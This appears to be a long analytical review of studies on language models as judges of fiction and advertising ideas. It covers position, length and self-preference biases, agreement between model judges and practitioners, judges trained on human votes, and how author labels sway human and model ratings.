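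Language models can change their verdicts on most pairs of long texts when the order is swapped. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7 per cent of the pairs in one collection, and GPT-5.2 did so for 55.6 per cent in another. Judging each pair in both orders keeps this from favouring either side, but it can't show which text the model prefers in those pairs, so each model in effect decided fewer than half of the pairs in its collection.

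### Length bias

A judge with length bias favours longer texts even when the extra words add nothing. Models probably learn this bias from human choices in which the better text also tended to be longer. In Fein and colleagues' data from Reddit, the more popular story was longer in 65 per cent of pairs. A small model they trained without correcting for this preferred the longer story in most cases. For their final collection, they discarded pairs until the longer story was the more popular one in half of those that remained.

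Someone using a ready-made judge can't change how it was trained. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting every text to the same length before judging. Cutting would ruin a story with a twist at the end, or an ad with its joke in the last line. A word limit in the brief, such as the 50 words that Bhat and colleagues allowed for campaign ideas, is a better remedy because it leaves little room for padding.

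### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or similar models. The leading explanation is familiarity. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and text resembling its own writing consists largely of words to which it gives a high probability. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that judges in effect treat this probability as quality. If that is right, a judge favours predictable text whoever wrote it, and would tend to underrate original ideas because they are hard to predict.

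A language model judge's preference for output from its own model family is sometimes small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma model chose Gemma output 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges did, and a LLaMA model chose LLaMA output 2.6 points more often.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was for answers that were better. Models' preference for their own worse answers persisted mainly where the judge did badly at the task. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and would choose another model's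 wrong answer just as readily. After they allowed for this, only 51 per cent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for about 90 per cent of the total preference measured.

Neither check works for a campaign idea. If Claude prefers an idea that Claude wrote, no answer key can show whether that idea was better. The researcher can only compare Claude's judgment with the judgments of people and other models.

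Nik Khah and Bahreini tested one part of the familiarity explanation directly. They followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. At each stage the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable to an outside model, by 7 to 9 per cent per word fragment for OLMo-2 and by about 24 to 25 per cent for Zephyr. But when the models were asked which story was better, no judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point with training, although the data can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

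So the training that makes models write more predictably may not make them rate predictable writing higher. The study used only ten story prompts and small models, and no model judged writing from its own family. The study also doesn't rule out that a judge rates predictable text higher before this training starts, and OLMo-2's raw model did so slightly.

### Full marks for machine stories

Tutone and colleagues compared a model judge with people on 200 short stories. People had written 100 of them for the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote 20 each in response to other prompts from the same forum. The 115 human raters ranged from professors and students to people outside universities, and each rated as many stories as they liked. The judge was Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which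 had written none of the stories. Everyone used the same five-point scale for the same 11 qualities. Six of them show the pattern:

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Model: human stories | Model: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
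| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two sets, rating the AI stories significantly higher only for elaboration and for authenticity, which the study defined as a genuine and personal voice. The model rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. On six of them it gave all hundred AI stories full marks, so those scores can't help anyone choose between the stories or between the five models that wrote them.

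Tutone and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards AI stories. The novelty ratings support this well, with a gap between the two sets of 0.70 points for the model and 0.15 for people. The evidence is weaker for overall creativity, where the model's gap (0.10) was no larger than people's (0.11). The model's gap was still statistically significant because its scores hardly varied. Its preference may be larger than the scale could show, since human stories already averaged 4.90 out of 5.

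The prompt may have encouraged the high marks. It defines a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect", and almost any competent story contains clear evidence of some detail or imagination. A scale that compared each story with others of its kind might have spread the scores out.

Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the model and people ranked the stories similarly, using only the human-written ones. Kendall's tau was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, compared with 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The model's surprise scores therefore gave no indication of which stories people would find surprising. Each story had only about two human ratings, and averages of so few ratings are noisy, which pulls every correlation towards zero. But the same raters scored elaboration, so noise explains the result for surprise only if they disagreed about surprise much more than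 about elaboration.

The model's creativity scores also seem to reflect a different idea of creativity from people's. They correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and were unrelated to its scores for surprise, while people's creativity ratings were closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise. Surprise is harder to detect in a text than the amount of detail because it depends on what the reader expected.

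The study's human ratings also have a weakness. Every story was available in Italian and English, and 105 of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers. Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian, so raters who read the Italian versions were judging machine-written sentences in both sets. This could have made the human and AI stories look more alike than they were.

No one told the model who had written each story, but removing the author's name may not blind a model judge. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can distinguish human from AI writing given a single text.

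Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, found signs of the same preference in other judges. They tested general-purpose models and reward models, which are trained to give scores that guide the training of other models. Both kinds were markedly worse at identifying the preferred story when a person had written it than when all the candidates came from language models.

### Where to put the ad

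Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested newer language models as judges of ads in chatbot answers. They took 258 conversations between users and a chatbot and added a matching ad before each answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They made each version with and without a label marking the ad as sponsored. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs. For each pair, they answered six questions, including which version read more naturally, which ad they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall. They could always declare a tie.

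Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, answered the same questions. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, the models changed their verdicts in 31.4 per cent of cases on average, and the most consistent model did so in 24.4 per cent. This strict count includes cases where a model declared a tie in one order and chose a version in the other.

The best model judge matched 48.1 per cent of the human answers for labelled ads and 50.3 per cent for unlabelled ones. Guessing at random among the three options would match about 33 per cent. It is hard to say how bad this is, because the 18,576 human judgments amount to one answer per question for each pair, so we cannot calculate how often two people would have agreed. The prompt also told the models to declare a tie when uncertain and not to reason step by step. The questionnaire for people shows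 no such instructions, so some of the mismatch may come from this difference.

Those problems can't explain the models' preferences about where an ad should go. People preferred unlabelled ads late in the answer and labelled ads after it. Seven of the eight models preferred the ad after the answer in both cases, often by a wide margin. Ai and colleagues express these preferences as Bradley-Terry strengths that add up to 1 across the four positions. For labelled ads, the position after the answer had a strength of 0.36 among people and 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Random halves of the human data gave almost the same strengths, so the difference doesn't come from a few odd answers.

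These findings concern where an ad is placed, not how it is written. Every version contained the same answer and advertising message, with only small wording changes to fit the ad's position, so the study can't show whether a model recognises good copy. The human raters were also not advertising professionals.

### Do newer models judge better?

*Reliability without Validity* reports that newer and larger models have less position bias on general chat, though they still have some. It is less clear whether their preferences are also closer to people's. In Han and Kim's study of chat, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the voters' ranking less closely than the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

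For fiction, *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on interactive stories that respond to the user's actions. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 72 complete stories. Separately, 12 people tried anonymised models with their own story ideas. Both groups put Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the top two places, but they disagreed about the middle of the ranking, where people liked Qwen3.5 and Doubao better than the model judges did.

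Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both a judge and one of the two best-placed competitors, but the human judges' verdicts make self-preference an unlikely explanation for its high placing. The study suggests that current model judges can pick out the strongest storytellers when the differences are large. Choosing between models of middling quality, or between sixteen closely matched ones, is harder.

Huang and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores because the judges differed in severity, with GPT-5.4-mini the strictest and Gemini the most lenient. Differences in severity alone don't change the ranking when every judge scores every competitor, so averaging is more useful for reducing the influence of any one judge's tastes. Combining judges has limits, though. In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of all eight leading models was less accurate than one small model trained on the human answers.

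### Training a judge on human choices

Researchers can also train a model to judge, using pairs labelled with the preferred text. Three studies report that a small model trained in this way beat much larger untrained ones:

| Study | Random guessing | Best untrained judge | Small model before training | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, two stories | 50% | 73% | 58% | 78% |
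| Xia and colleagues, four stories | 25% | 66% | 54% | 75% |
| Ai and colleagues, labelled ads | 33% | 48% | 40% | 51% |
| Ai and colleagues, unlabelled ads | 33% | 50% | 37% | 56% |

The small models have about 8 billion parameters each, so they are cheap to run. The best untrained judges for the two kinds of story were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both are long out of date, and a current model might close those gaps. The ad comparison used models from 2025 and 2026.

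Fein and colleagues reached 78 per cent accuracy with a model that scores each story, and about the same with one that only names the better story. Having the model explain its reasoning before giving a verdict lowered accuracy to 72 per cent. This is surprising, because written reasoning usually helps in mathematics, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it as a remedy for position bias. Fein and colleagues think that reasoning adds noise to judgements of taste. Another possibility is that the model learned the preferences of GPT-4.1, which wrote the example explanations and was itself right on only 70 per cent of pairs.

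Selecting the data carefully mattered more than having a lot of it. Fein and colleagues also excluded stories with fewer than ten upvotes, and ended up with under 44,000 training pairs. A small model trained on more than a million pairs without the length correction reached about 70 per cent at best.

### Whose taste does a trained judge learn?

A judge trained on Reddit votes learns what Reddit users prefer. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke. In the winning story for a prompt that asked for a twist ending in 50 words, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then pours out some shampoo and begins to wash her hair. An analysis of the wider collection found that witty dialogue and characters' inner thoughts helped a story win, while long explanations of an invented world hurt its chances. These preferences are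 reasonable, but they come from people who read very short fiction on a forum.

Even the best untrained judge's score may partly reflect knowledge of Reddit. Three of the prompts Fein and colleagues tried asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes, and they kept the prompt that worked best for each model family.

The trained judge's preferences did not carry over well to new AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote sets of 64 stories for 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred the story it had picked as best only 56.4 per cent of the time. Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that the judge works on AI stories. The result is better than chance, but each pair contrasted the judge's highest- and lowest-rated stories, so a judge with the crowd's preferences should have done much better, unless the 64 stories were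 nearly all alike.

The judge did even worse on five tests of writing quality developed by other people, which mostly compare drafts and edits of AI text. It scored close to chance on four of them. One of these used material from *Art or Artifice?*, in which experts strongly preferred stories from *The New Yorker*, and the judge was right on 68 of 144 pairs (47 per cent). Training on readers' votes evidently did not bring its choices into line with those of literary experts.

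Xia and colleagues took some of their labels from other models. To build their test, they had four language models score the AI stories. People checked the result where these models broadly agreed, and ranked the stories themselves where the models strongly disagreed. A person who checks a ranking may accept one that they would not have produced. The roughly 100,000 training pairs relied on people even less. About 6,000 came from readership figures on Douban, a Chinese website. Another 30,000 paired a human story with a version that a model had deliberately damaged, for example by changing the ending. For 10,000 more, the researchers assumed that a continuation written with sight of the human original would be better than one written without it. The remaining pairs make up about half the total, and a language model chose the winner in most of them.

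The trained judge was better than others at recognising the preferred story when a person had written it, and Xia and colleagues attribute this to its training on human writing. But that training included tens of thousands of pairs in which the human version was the right answer by design. The judge may have learned to recognise both human writing and good writing, and a test in which the human story always wins can't show which it relied on. A more convincing result comes from a test in which Llama 3.1 wrote every story, 16 for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. When the trained judge and a rival each picked a favourite from a set, people preferred the rival's pick less than 30 per cent of the time.

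For advertising, Ai and colleagues trained a small model on direct human answers. The training and test sets used different conversations, but the same twelve people supplied the answers in both. Some of the model's improvement could therefore come from learning those people's habits, such as how often they declare a tie. An agency that trained a judge on the verdicts of a dozen of its staff would have the same problem, and could measure it by testing the judge on verdicts from colleagues who did not contribute to the training data.

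## Advertising professionals and model judges on the same comparisons

*Creativity Benchmark* tested model judges against the people who normally judge marketing ideas. Practitioners compared 11,012 pairs of AI-written responses, and three language models then judged the same pairs. The two sets of rankings match poorly. Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges can't substitute for human evaluation, but the practitioners' rankings are too uncertain to settle the question.

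### How the practitioners voted

Sixteen models answered three kinds of brief for 100 brands, including Nike, Chanel, Pedigree and Vodafone. The Ideas brief, described earlier, was for a big campaign idea in under 50 words. The Insights brief was for a surprising observation, in under ten words, that the brand could build a campaign around. The Wild Ideas brief was for a campaign that no traditional agency would dare to present, also in under 50 words. The models were told not to explain or justify their ideas, so practitioners judged each one without the argument an agency would normally make for it.

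Seven trade bodies, including D&AD and the American Association of Advertising Agencies, invited people through newsletters and forums, and 678 volunteered. Strategists and planners were the largest group, and many others were marketers, copywriters or art directors. The voting lasted four weeks from 10 June 2025, according to Springboards' press release *World’s first LLM benchmark for creativity finds AI tools are more similar* (2025).

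Participants saw two responses in random order and picked the one they preferred, called them too similar, or skipped the pair. They had no rubric, and the site named the models only after each vote. Mitchell (2025) reported in *World's first LLM creativity benchmark launches for advertising* that the organisers called the interface "Tinder for Ideas" and promised participants feedback on their own taste. The average participant cast 16 votes. After 15 votes, the site showed each person a provisional personal ranking of the models, but each model had appeared only about twice by then, so the ranking was mostly luck.

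The paper's three authors all work for Springboards, which sells an AI brainstorming tool and counts more than 150 agencies as partners. Springboards' *Advertising Industry Associations Partner to Launch World’s First LLM Benchmark for Creativity* (2025) called the project "independent" and "backed by Springboards". The paper advises agencies to worry less about which model ranks first, use models to get a wide range of ideas, and let people choose among them. That advice suits the company's business. In April 2026 Springboards launched Flint, a language model that it promotes for the variety of its ideas. It had set up the research team behind Flint in late 2024, before the voting began. These ties don't make the data suspect, because outsiders cast the votes, but the paper's conclusions deserve a careful check against the numbers.

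### What the practitioners preferred

Across all three kinds of brief, DeepSeek Chat came first, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek Reasoner, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came last. The differences were small. As calculated earlier, the highest-rated model would beat the lowest only about 61 per cent of the time.

The models' ranking changed with the brief. DeepSeek Chat led on Ideas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on Wild Ideas, and GPT-4o was among the leaders on Insights, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did comparatively badly. The ranking also varied between groups of voters. Australian and British practitioners tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3. Men ranked DeepSeek Chat first, while women preferred DeepSeek Reasoner. According to the press release, the national differences suggest that culture affects what people consider good creative work. But models this close can easily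 change places by chance, and Bhat and colleagues warn that the rankings within subgroups may be unstable.

Practitioners compared single responses, so their votes couldn't reflect how varied a model's ideas were. Bhat and colleagues measured variety separately by having each model answer every brief ten times and calculating how far apart the answers were in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied the most. Practitioners liked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's individual ideas but ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro low on the Ideas brief, so a model's ideas can be varied without typically being good. Nobody tested whether a wider choice led practitioners to a better final idea, though the advice to value variety assumes it does.

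### The same pairs, judged by models

The model judges were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each judged the pairs under three different prompts:

- The strategist prompt asks which idea is more unique, unexpected and unforgettable.
- The surprise prompt asks how original and unexpected an idea is.
- The fiction prompt, adapted from a test called EQ-Bench, lists qualities such as authentic characters, a coherent plot and atmosphere, which is odd for a one-sentence campaign idea.

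Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. For each kind of brief, Bhat and colleagues ranked the 16 models by each judge's verdicts and calculated Spearman's rho between that ranking and the practitioners'.

| Prompt | Brief | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Ideas | 0.482 | 0.432 | 0.321 |
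| Strategist | Wild Ideas | 0.597 | 0.409 | 0.338 |
| Strategist | Insights | 0.309 | 0.168 | 0.129 |
| Surprise | Ideas | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| Surprise | Wild Ideas | 0.597 | 0.409 | 0.265 |
| Surprise | Insights | 0.321 | 0.218 | 0.041 |
| Fiction | Ideas | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.241 |
| Fiction | Wild Ideas | 0.629 | 0.565 | 0.300 |
| Fiction | Insights | 0.329 | 0.521 | 0.144 |

All 27 correlations are positive, and their average is 0.34. Claude 4 Sonnet averages 0.43, GPT-4o 0.38 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.23. The judges came closest to practitioners on Wild Ideas, with an average of 0.46, and did worst on Insights, with 0.24. (Two of the Wild Ideas values are identical under the strategist and surprise prompts, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

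The prompts differ much less, with averages between 0.31 and 0.37. The fiction prompt has the highest average, although questions about characters and plot shouldn't be the best guide to an advertising idea. Either the wording had little effect on how closely these judges matched practitioners, or the differences between the prompts are due to chance.

With only 16 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.50 for us to be reasonably confident that it isn't zero, and five of the 27 correlations do. A single correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7.

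All 27 correlations are positive, which suggests some shared taste, but two things weaken this evidence. The nine results for each kind of brief all use the same practitioner ranking, so they tend to rise and fall together. Much of the agreement may also come from one easy judgment. Practitioners and model judges both usually ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Bhat and colleagues included as a historical baseline, near the bottom. If both put it last and their rankings of the other 15 models were unrelated, the expected correlation would still be 0.18, about half the observed average.

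### What the judges favoured

The judges often put o3 near the top, while practitioners as a whole placed it around the middle. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this fits the strategist prompt's emphasis on clarity and structure. But the prompt in their appendix doesn't mention structure, and it refers to clarity only in the phrase "a clear, defining moment". The judges may instead have found o3's ideas more original, since GPT-4o also gave o3 the highest originality scores on three of the paper's four general creativity tests.

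This preference for o3 explains very little of the mismatch. If a judge moved o3 from eighth place to first but otherwise copied the practitioners' ranking, its ranking would still have a correlation of 0.92 with theirs. The preference is also not unique to models, since the American practitioners liked o3 best too.

Bhat and colleagues cite Gemini 2.0 Flash's high rating of Llama 3.1 405B on the Ideas brief as another example of a judge's bias. But practitioners also put that model in their top three on Ideas, so the judge seems to have agreed with them here.

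GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were contestants as well as judges, so self-preference could have affected the results. The paper doesn't report whether they favoured their own ideas. Claude 4 Sonnet was not a contestant, but two older Claude models were. Practitioners put one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first on the Wild Ideas brief, so favouring the older models could have raised Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement with practitioners. Its correlations were highest on that brief, but the other two judges also did best there, so family preference isn't needed to explain the pattern.

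Springboards' *Breaking the Benchmark*, a summary for the advertising industry, adds that the model judges were "5–10× more confident than humans". The paper mentions "unwarranted confidence" but doesn't define confidence or give that figure. Greater confidence may mean wider gaps between the strengths fitted to the judges' verdicts. A single model that applies the same taste to every pair will produce wider gaps than 678 people whose tastes partly cancel out, even if each person is just as sure of their choices.

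### How much of the practitioners' ranking is chance?

Bhat and colleagues don't report margins of error for the models' strengths, how many comparisons ended in a draw or a skip, or how often two practitioners agreed. The estimates below are therefore not from the paper, and they assume that the comparisons were evenly divided among the models and the three kinds of brief.

Each kind of brief then has about 3,670 comparisons, and each model appears in about 459 of them. If all the models were equally good, a model's share of wins would vary by chance with a standard error of √(0.25/459), or 2.3 percentage points. Near an even split, each percentage point corresponds to about 0.04 in Bradley-Terry strength, so the standard error of a model's strength is about 0.09. By chance alone, the highest and lowest estimates for 16 equally good models would typically be about 3.5 standard errors apart,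 or about 0.33. Draws and skips would widen this gap because they leave fewer decisive votes.

According to Bhat and colleagues, the gap between the highest and lowest strengths for one kind of brief "rarely exceeds 0.3". If that is right, the practitioners' three separate rankings look much like chance results, and a low correlation with them is almost no evidence about a judge.

But the 0.3 doesn't fit the paper's other results. A model's combined strength is roughly the average of its strengths on the three kinds of brief, so a gap of 0.45 in the combined ranking requires the separate gaps to average at least about 0.45. Perhaps the 0.3 leaves out GPT-3.5 Turbo. The combined ranking is more reliable, because each model appears in it about 1,376 times and chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.19.

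Suppose instead that the models' true strengths are as spread out as the combined ranking suggests, and are the same for every kind of brief. Real differences would then account for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in each separate ranking. The remaining noise would lower correlations, so even a perfectly consistent judge with exactly the practitioners' taste should reach only about 0.78. The model judges averaged 0.34, far enough below that to suggest a difference in taste as well as noise in the rankings. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.61 on Wild Ideas, which would put its taste fairly close to the practitioners'.

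The same data therefore support two very different conclusions about the judges, depending on a spread that the paper describes inconsistently.

### Can a model replace a practitioner?

Mumbrella's *Missing spark*, a trade-press report on the study, told readers not to "place any value on the AI's opinion" of its own creativity. Bhat and colleagues are more careful. They write that a model judge might serve as a coarse filter but "must not substitute for expert review".

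This advice is reasonable for these three judges. None of them has been shown to rank closely matched models as practitioners would, and changing the judge often changed the ranking. All three are also out of date, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

Supporting a general claim that models can't replace practitioners requires comparing models with the realistic alternative, a different panel of practitioners. Under the more favourable assumptions above, rankings from two random halves of the panel for one kind of brief would correlate at only about 0.43. A new panel of that size would also often disagree with the published ranking, so the model judges' low correlations overstate what an agency would lose by using a model.

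Bhat and colleagues could check this with their existing votes by splitting the participants into two random halves and ranking the models separately in each. Ai and colleagues ran a similar check on their ad-placement data, splitting it by conversation, and got reliabilities of 0.975 for labelled ads and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. They compared only four positions and had 258 comparisons for each pair in each labelling condition. *Creativity Benchmark* has about 31 comparisons for each pair of models on one kind of brief.

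The study also makes poor use of its data. Each correlation is calculated from 16 models, although the judges and practitioners gave verdicts on 11,012 pairs of responses. The paper doesn't report the share of pairs on which a judge chose the same response as the practitioner, which would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. This figure would also help agencies assess whether a judge can choose which of two ideas to develop, a decision they face more often than which model is best. The paper also omits the correlation between the judges and the combined practitioner ranking, which is the most reliable ranking in the study.

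Interpreting that share requires knowing how often two practitioners agree about the same pair, which the study was not designed to measure. Sixteen models form 120 pairs for each of the 300 combinations of brand and brief, which gives 36,000 pairs even if each model wrote only one response per combination. With 11,012 votes, most of the pairs that practitioners saw were probably judged only once.

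### Crowds and general creativity tests

Bhat and colleagues assumed that crowd raters often lack the necessary knowledge, but they didn't test a crowd on these briefs. The assumption is plausible, because trained and lay readers had different preferences in the experiments on fiction. Leaving out the votes of participants who worked outside the industry hardly changed the rankings, but there were too few of them to have much effect even if their taste was completely different.

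The study tested whether general creativity tests predict practitioners' preferences. The 16 models answered 20 questions of each of four types: finding new uses for objects or improving them, imagining the consequences of a strange event, writing short fiction and solving practical problems. GPT-4o scored the answers on qualities such as originality and elaboration. Bhat and colleagues report seven correlations between these scores and the practitioners' ranking. They range from −0.10 to 0.33, so none can be distinguished from zero.

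They take this as a sign that performance on these tests doesn't carry over to marketing. However, the scores came from a model judge, and the same paper warns against relying on model judges. Some scores also did little or nothing to separate the models. GPT-4o gave all the models full marks for the number of uses and improvements they listed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored the same answers for originality and gave seven of the 16 models a 4 out of 5 on all 20 questions. The study can't show whether the weak correlations come from the tests, the scoring or a real difference between general creativity and creativity in advertising.

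### Newer benchmarks

Agreement between judges depends heavily on how different the options are. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three experts compare 250 pairs of items, including posters, brand designs, book covers and technical diagrams. On brand designs, such as logos and packaging, the experts agreed completely and all five models tested chose the same winners. The better item came first in 95.6 per cent of pairs in the original data, but the models still made no mistakes on brand designs after the researchers shuffled the order. Wu and colleagues conclude that the pairs were too easy. A model judge can evidently recognise bad design when the alternative is clearly better, but that is much easier than choosing between the closely matched ideas in *Creativity Benchmark*.

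A harder test provides stronger evidence that model judges differ from professionals. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports how well 14 language models predicted people's preferences between pieces of writing. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, which reuses part of the collection, eleven professional writing evaluators trained for eight hours, then scored texts from 0 to 3 on creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair qualified only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least one point. The texts in each pair were similar in length and free of factual and grammatical errors, so a judge couldn't choose by looking for mistakes.

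The 14 models were right 53.9 per cent of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Reward models averaged 58.2 per cent, and models with stronger reasoning did no better than the others. These results are more direct evidence than the correlations in *Creativity Benchmark*, because they measure agreement on individual pairs for which people had a clear preference. But promotional writing was only one of eight categories, the evaluators weren't advertising practitioners, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

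Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, measured how far creative professionals agree. They had 28 freelance creatives compare AI-made ad images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps at three stages of work, with about five people judging each type. They tested no model judges or advertising copy. Agreement on ad images rose from 0.345 for early ideas to 0.436 for mock-ups and 0.549 for nearly finished images, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

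These figures overstate agreement, because five people ranking at random would average 0.2. With five judges, 0.345 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.18 between two professionals, and 0.549 to about 0.44. Comments about typography rose from 3 to about 34 per cent in the final stage, and problems such as illegible text are easier to agree on than the direction of a campaign. For web pages, agreement instead fell from 0.484 at the first stage to 0.333 at the last, when all the models produced usable pages and judges chose by personal taste.

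Both patterns suggest that professionals agree more when some of the work has an obvious fault than when all of it is acceptable. The one-sentence ideas in *Creativity Benchmark* have no typography to get wrong, and most came from models that practitioners found about equally good.

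## Blinding and anonymised comparison

Blinding means hiding from the judge who or what produced an output. *Creativity Benchmark* and most of the experiments on fiction used it. It matters because people often rate the same words differently when they believe a person wrote them, and the effect can be even stronger in language models. But removing the names doesn't help if the judge can recognise the source from the writing.

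### What to hide, and what to keep equal

A study can hide whether a person or a model wrote a text, which model wrote it, or the condition it was written under, such as the prompt. Bhat and colleagues hid the models' names, but their participants knew that AI had written everything because they had joined a test of language models. Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared human with machine writing and did not tell their judges during the study which was which.

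Hiding names does little if the texts differ in some other obvious way. One side's text may always come first, be twice as long, or open with a phrase like "Here is the rewritten version:", which Haverals and Martin deleted from model output in *The human-authorship halo* (2025). Researchers therefore shuffle the order, give both sides the same brief and length limit, and remove formatting that only one side uses. Chakrabarty and Dhillon held their writers strictly to the length of the passage they were imitating.

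Judges should also never see their own work, because a copywriter will recognise her own headline even without a name on it. Famous work causes the same problem. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the original authors' passages out of the quality comparison because judges might have read them or could find them online. If an agency tests AI ideas against a celebrated past campaign, judges who follow advertising will recognise the campaign, so the test won't be blind for them.

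### The same ad with and without its author

A 2023 experiment tested the effect of naming the author of an advertisement. Ten professional content creators at a large consulting firm wrote ads for products such as an air fryer, and messages for causes such as recycling, each in under 100 words. GPT-4 did the same tasks. In a third version, the professionals could use GPT-4's text as a draft, and in a fourth, GPT-4 could use theirs.

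Then 1,203 people recruited online rated the texts. Each person saw texts from only one of the four sources, and gave a satisfaction score from 1 to 7 and the most they would pay for the text if they were the seller. A third were told nothing about who had written the texts, a third were told that professionals, GPT-4 or both might have written them, and the rest were told the actual source.

People who knew nothing about the source preferred the texts for which GPT-4 determined the final version. Naming a professional as the sole author raised the price people would pay by about 20 per cent, while naming GPT-4 or a mixture of the two made no significant difference. Ratings didn't rise when people heard only that top professionals might be involved, so the firm's reputation can't easily explain the result. The researchers called this preference favouritism towards humans rather than aversion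 to AI.

The evidence for that distinction is weaker than the evidence that names matter. The study found no significant drop for AI text, but with only about 100 people in each group, it could have missed one. Satisfaction with the professionals' texts rose by only 0.09 points. The paper reports this rise as significant, but chance could easily produce a gap that small if people's average ratings typically differed by even half a point. Even with the sources named, people rated GPT-4's texts as highly as the professionals' or higher.

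### How far labels move a choice

Labels had a much larger effect in the experiments in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024). Mechanical Turk workers compared a human text with one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. The texts were rewritten Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels, with the AI text labelled "Human Generated".

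Zhu and colleagues report that labels shifted preference by "over 30%", which is a relative change. For the Wikipedia texts, the share of workers choosing the human version rose by 16 percentage points, from 48.8 per cent without labels to 64.8 per cent with correct ones, a relative increase of about a third.

Haverals and Martin used the same three conditions with 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage, and 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style. The clearest measure of a label's power is how much the choice changes when the labels are swapped:

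| Judges and texts | Chose human text: no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Change from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Wikipedia texts | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |
| Haverals and Martin, people | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 points |
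| Haverals and Martin, models | 50.6% | 70.2% | 35.9% | 34.3 points |

In every row, judges were evenly or nearly evenly split when they saw no labels. Adding labels led them to favour whichever text was labelled human, except that people judging the correctly labelled Queneau passages remained close to an even split.

### A study that found nothing

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a study with preregistered hypotheses, found no reliable effect of author labels on ratings of short fiction. Each participant read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story was labelled as the work of "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", labelled as Claude's, or given no author line. On a seven-point scale averaged over creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, it scored 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37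 with none.

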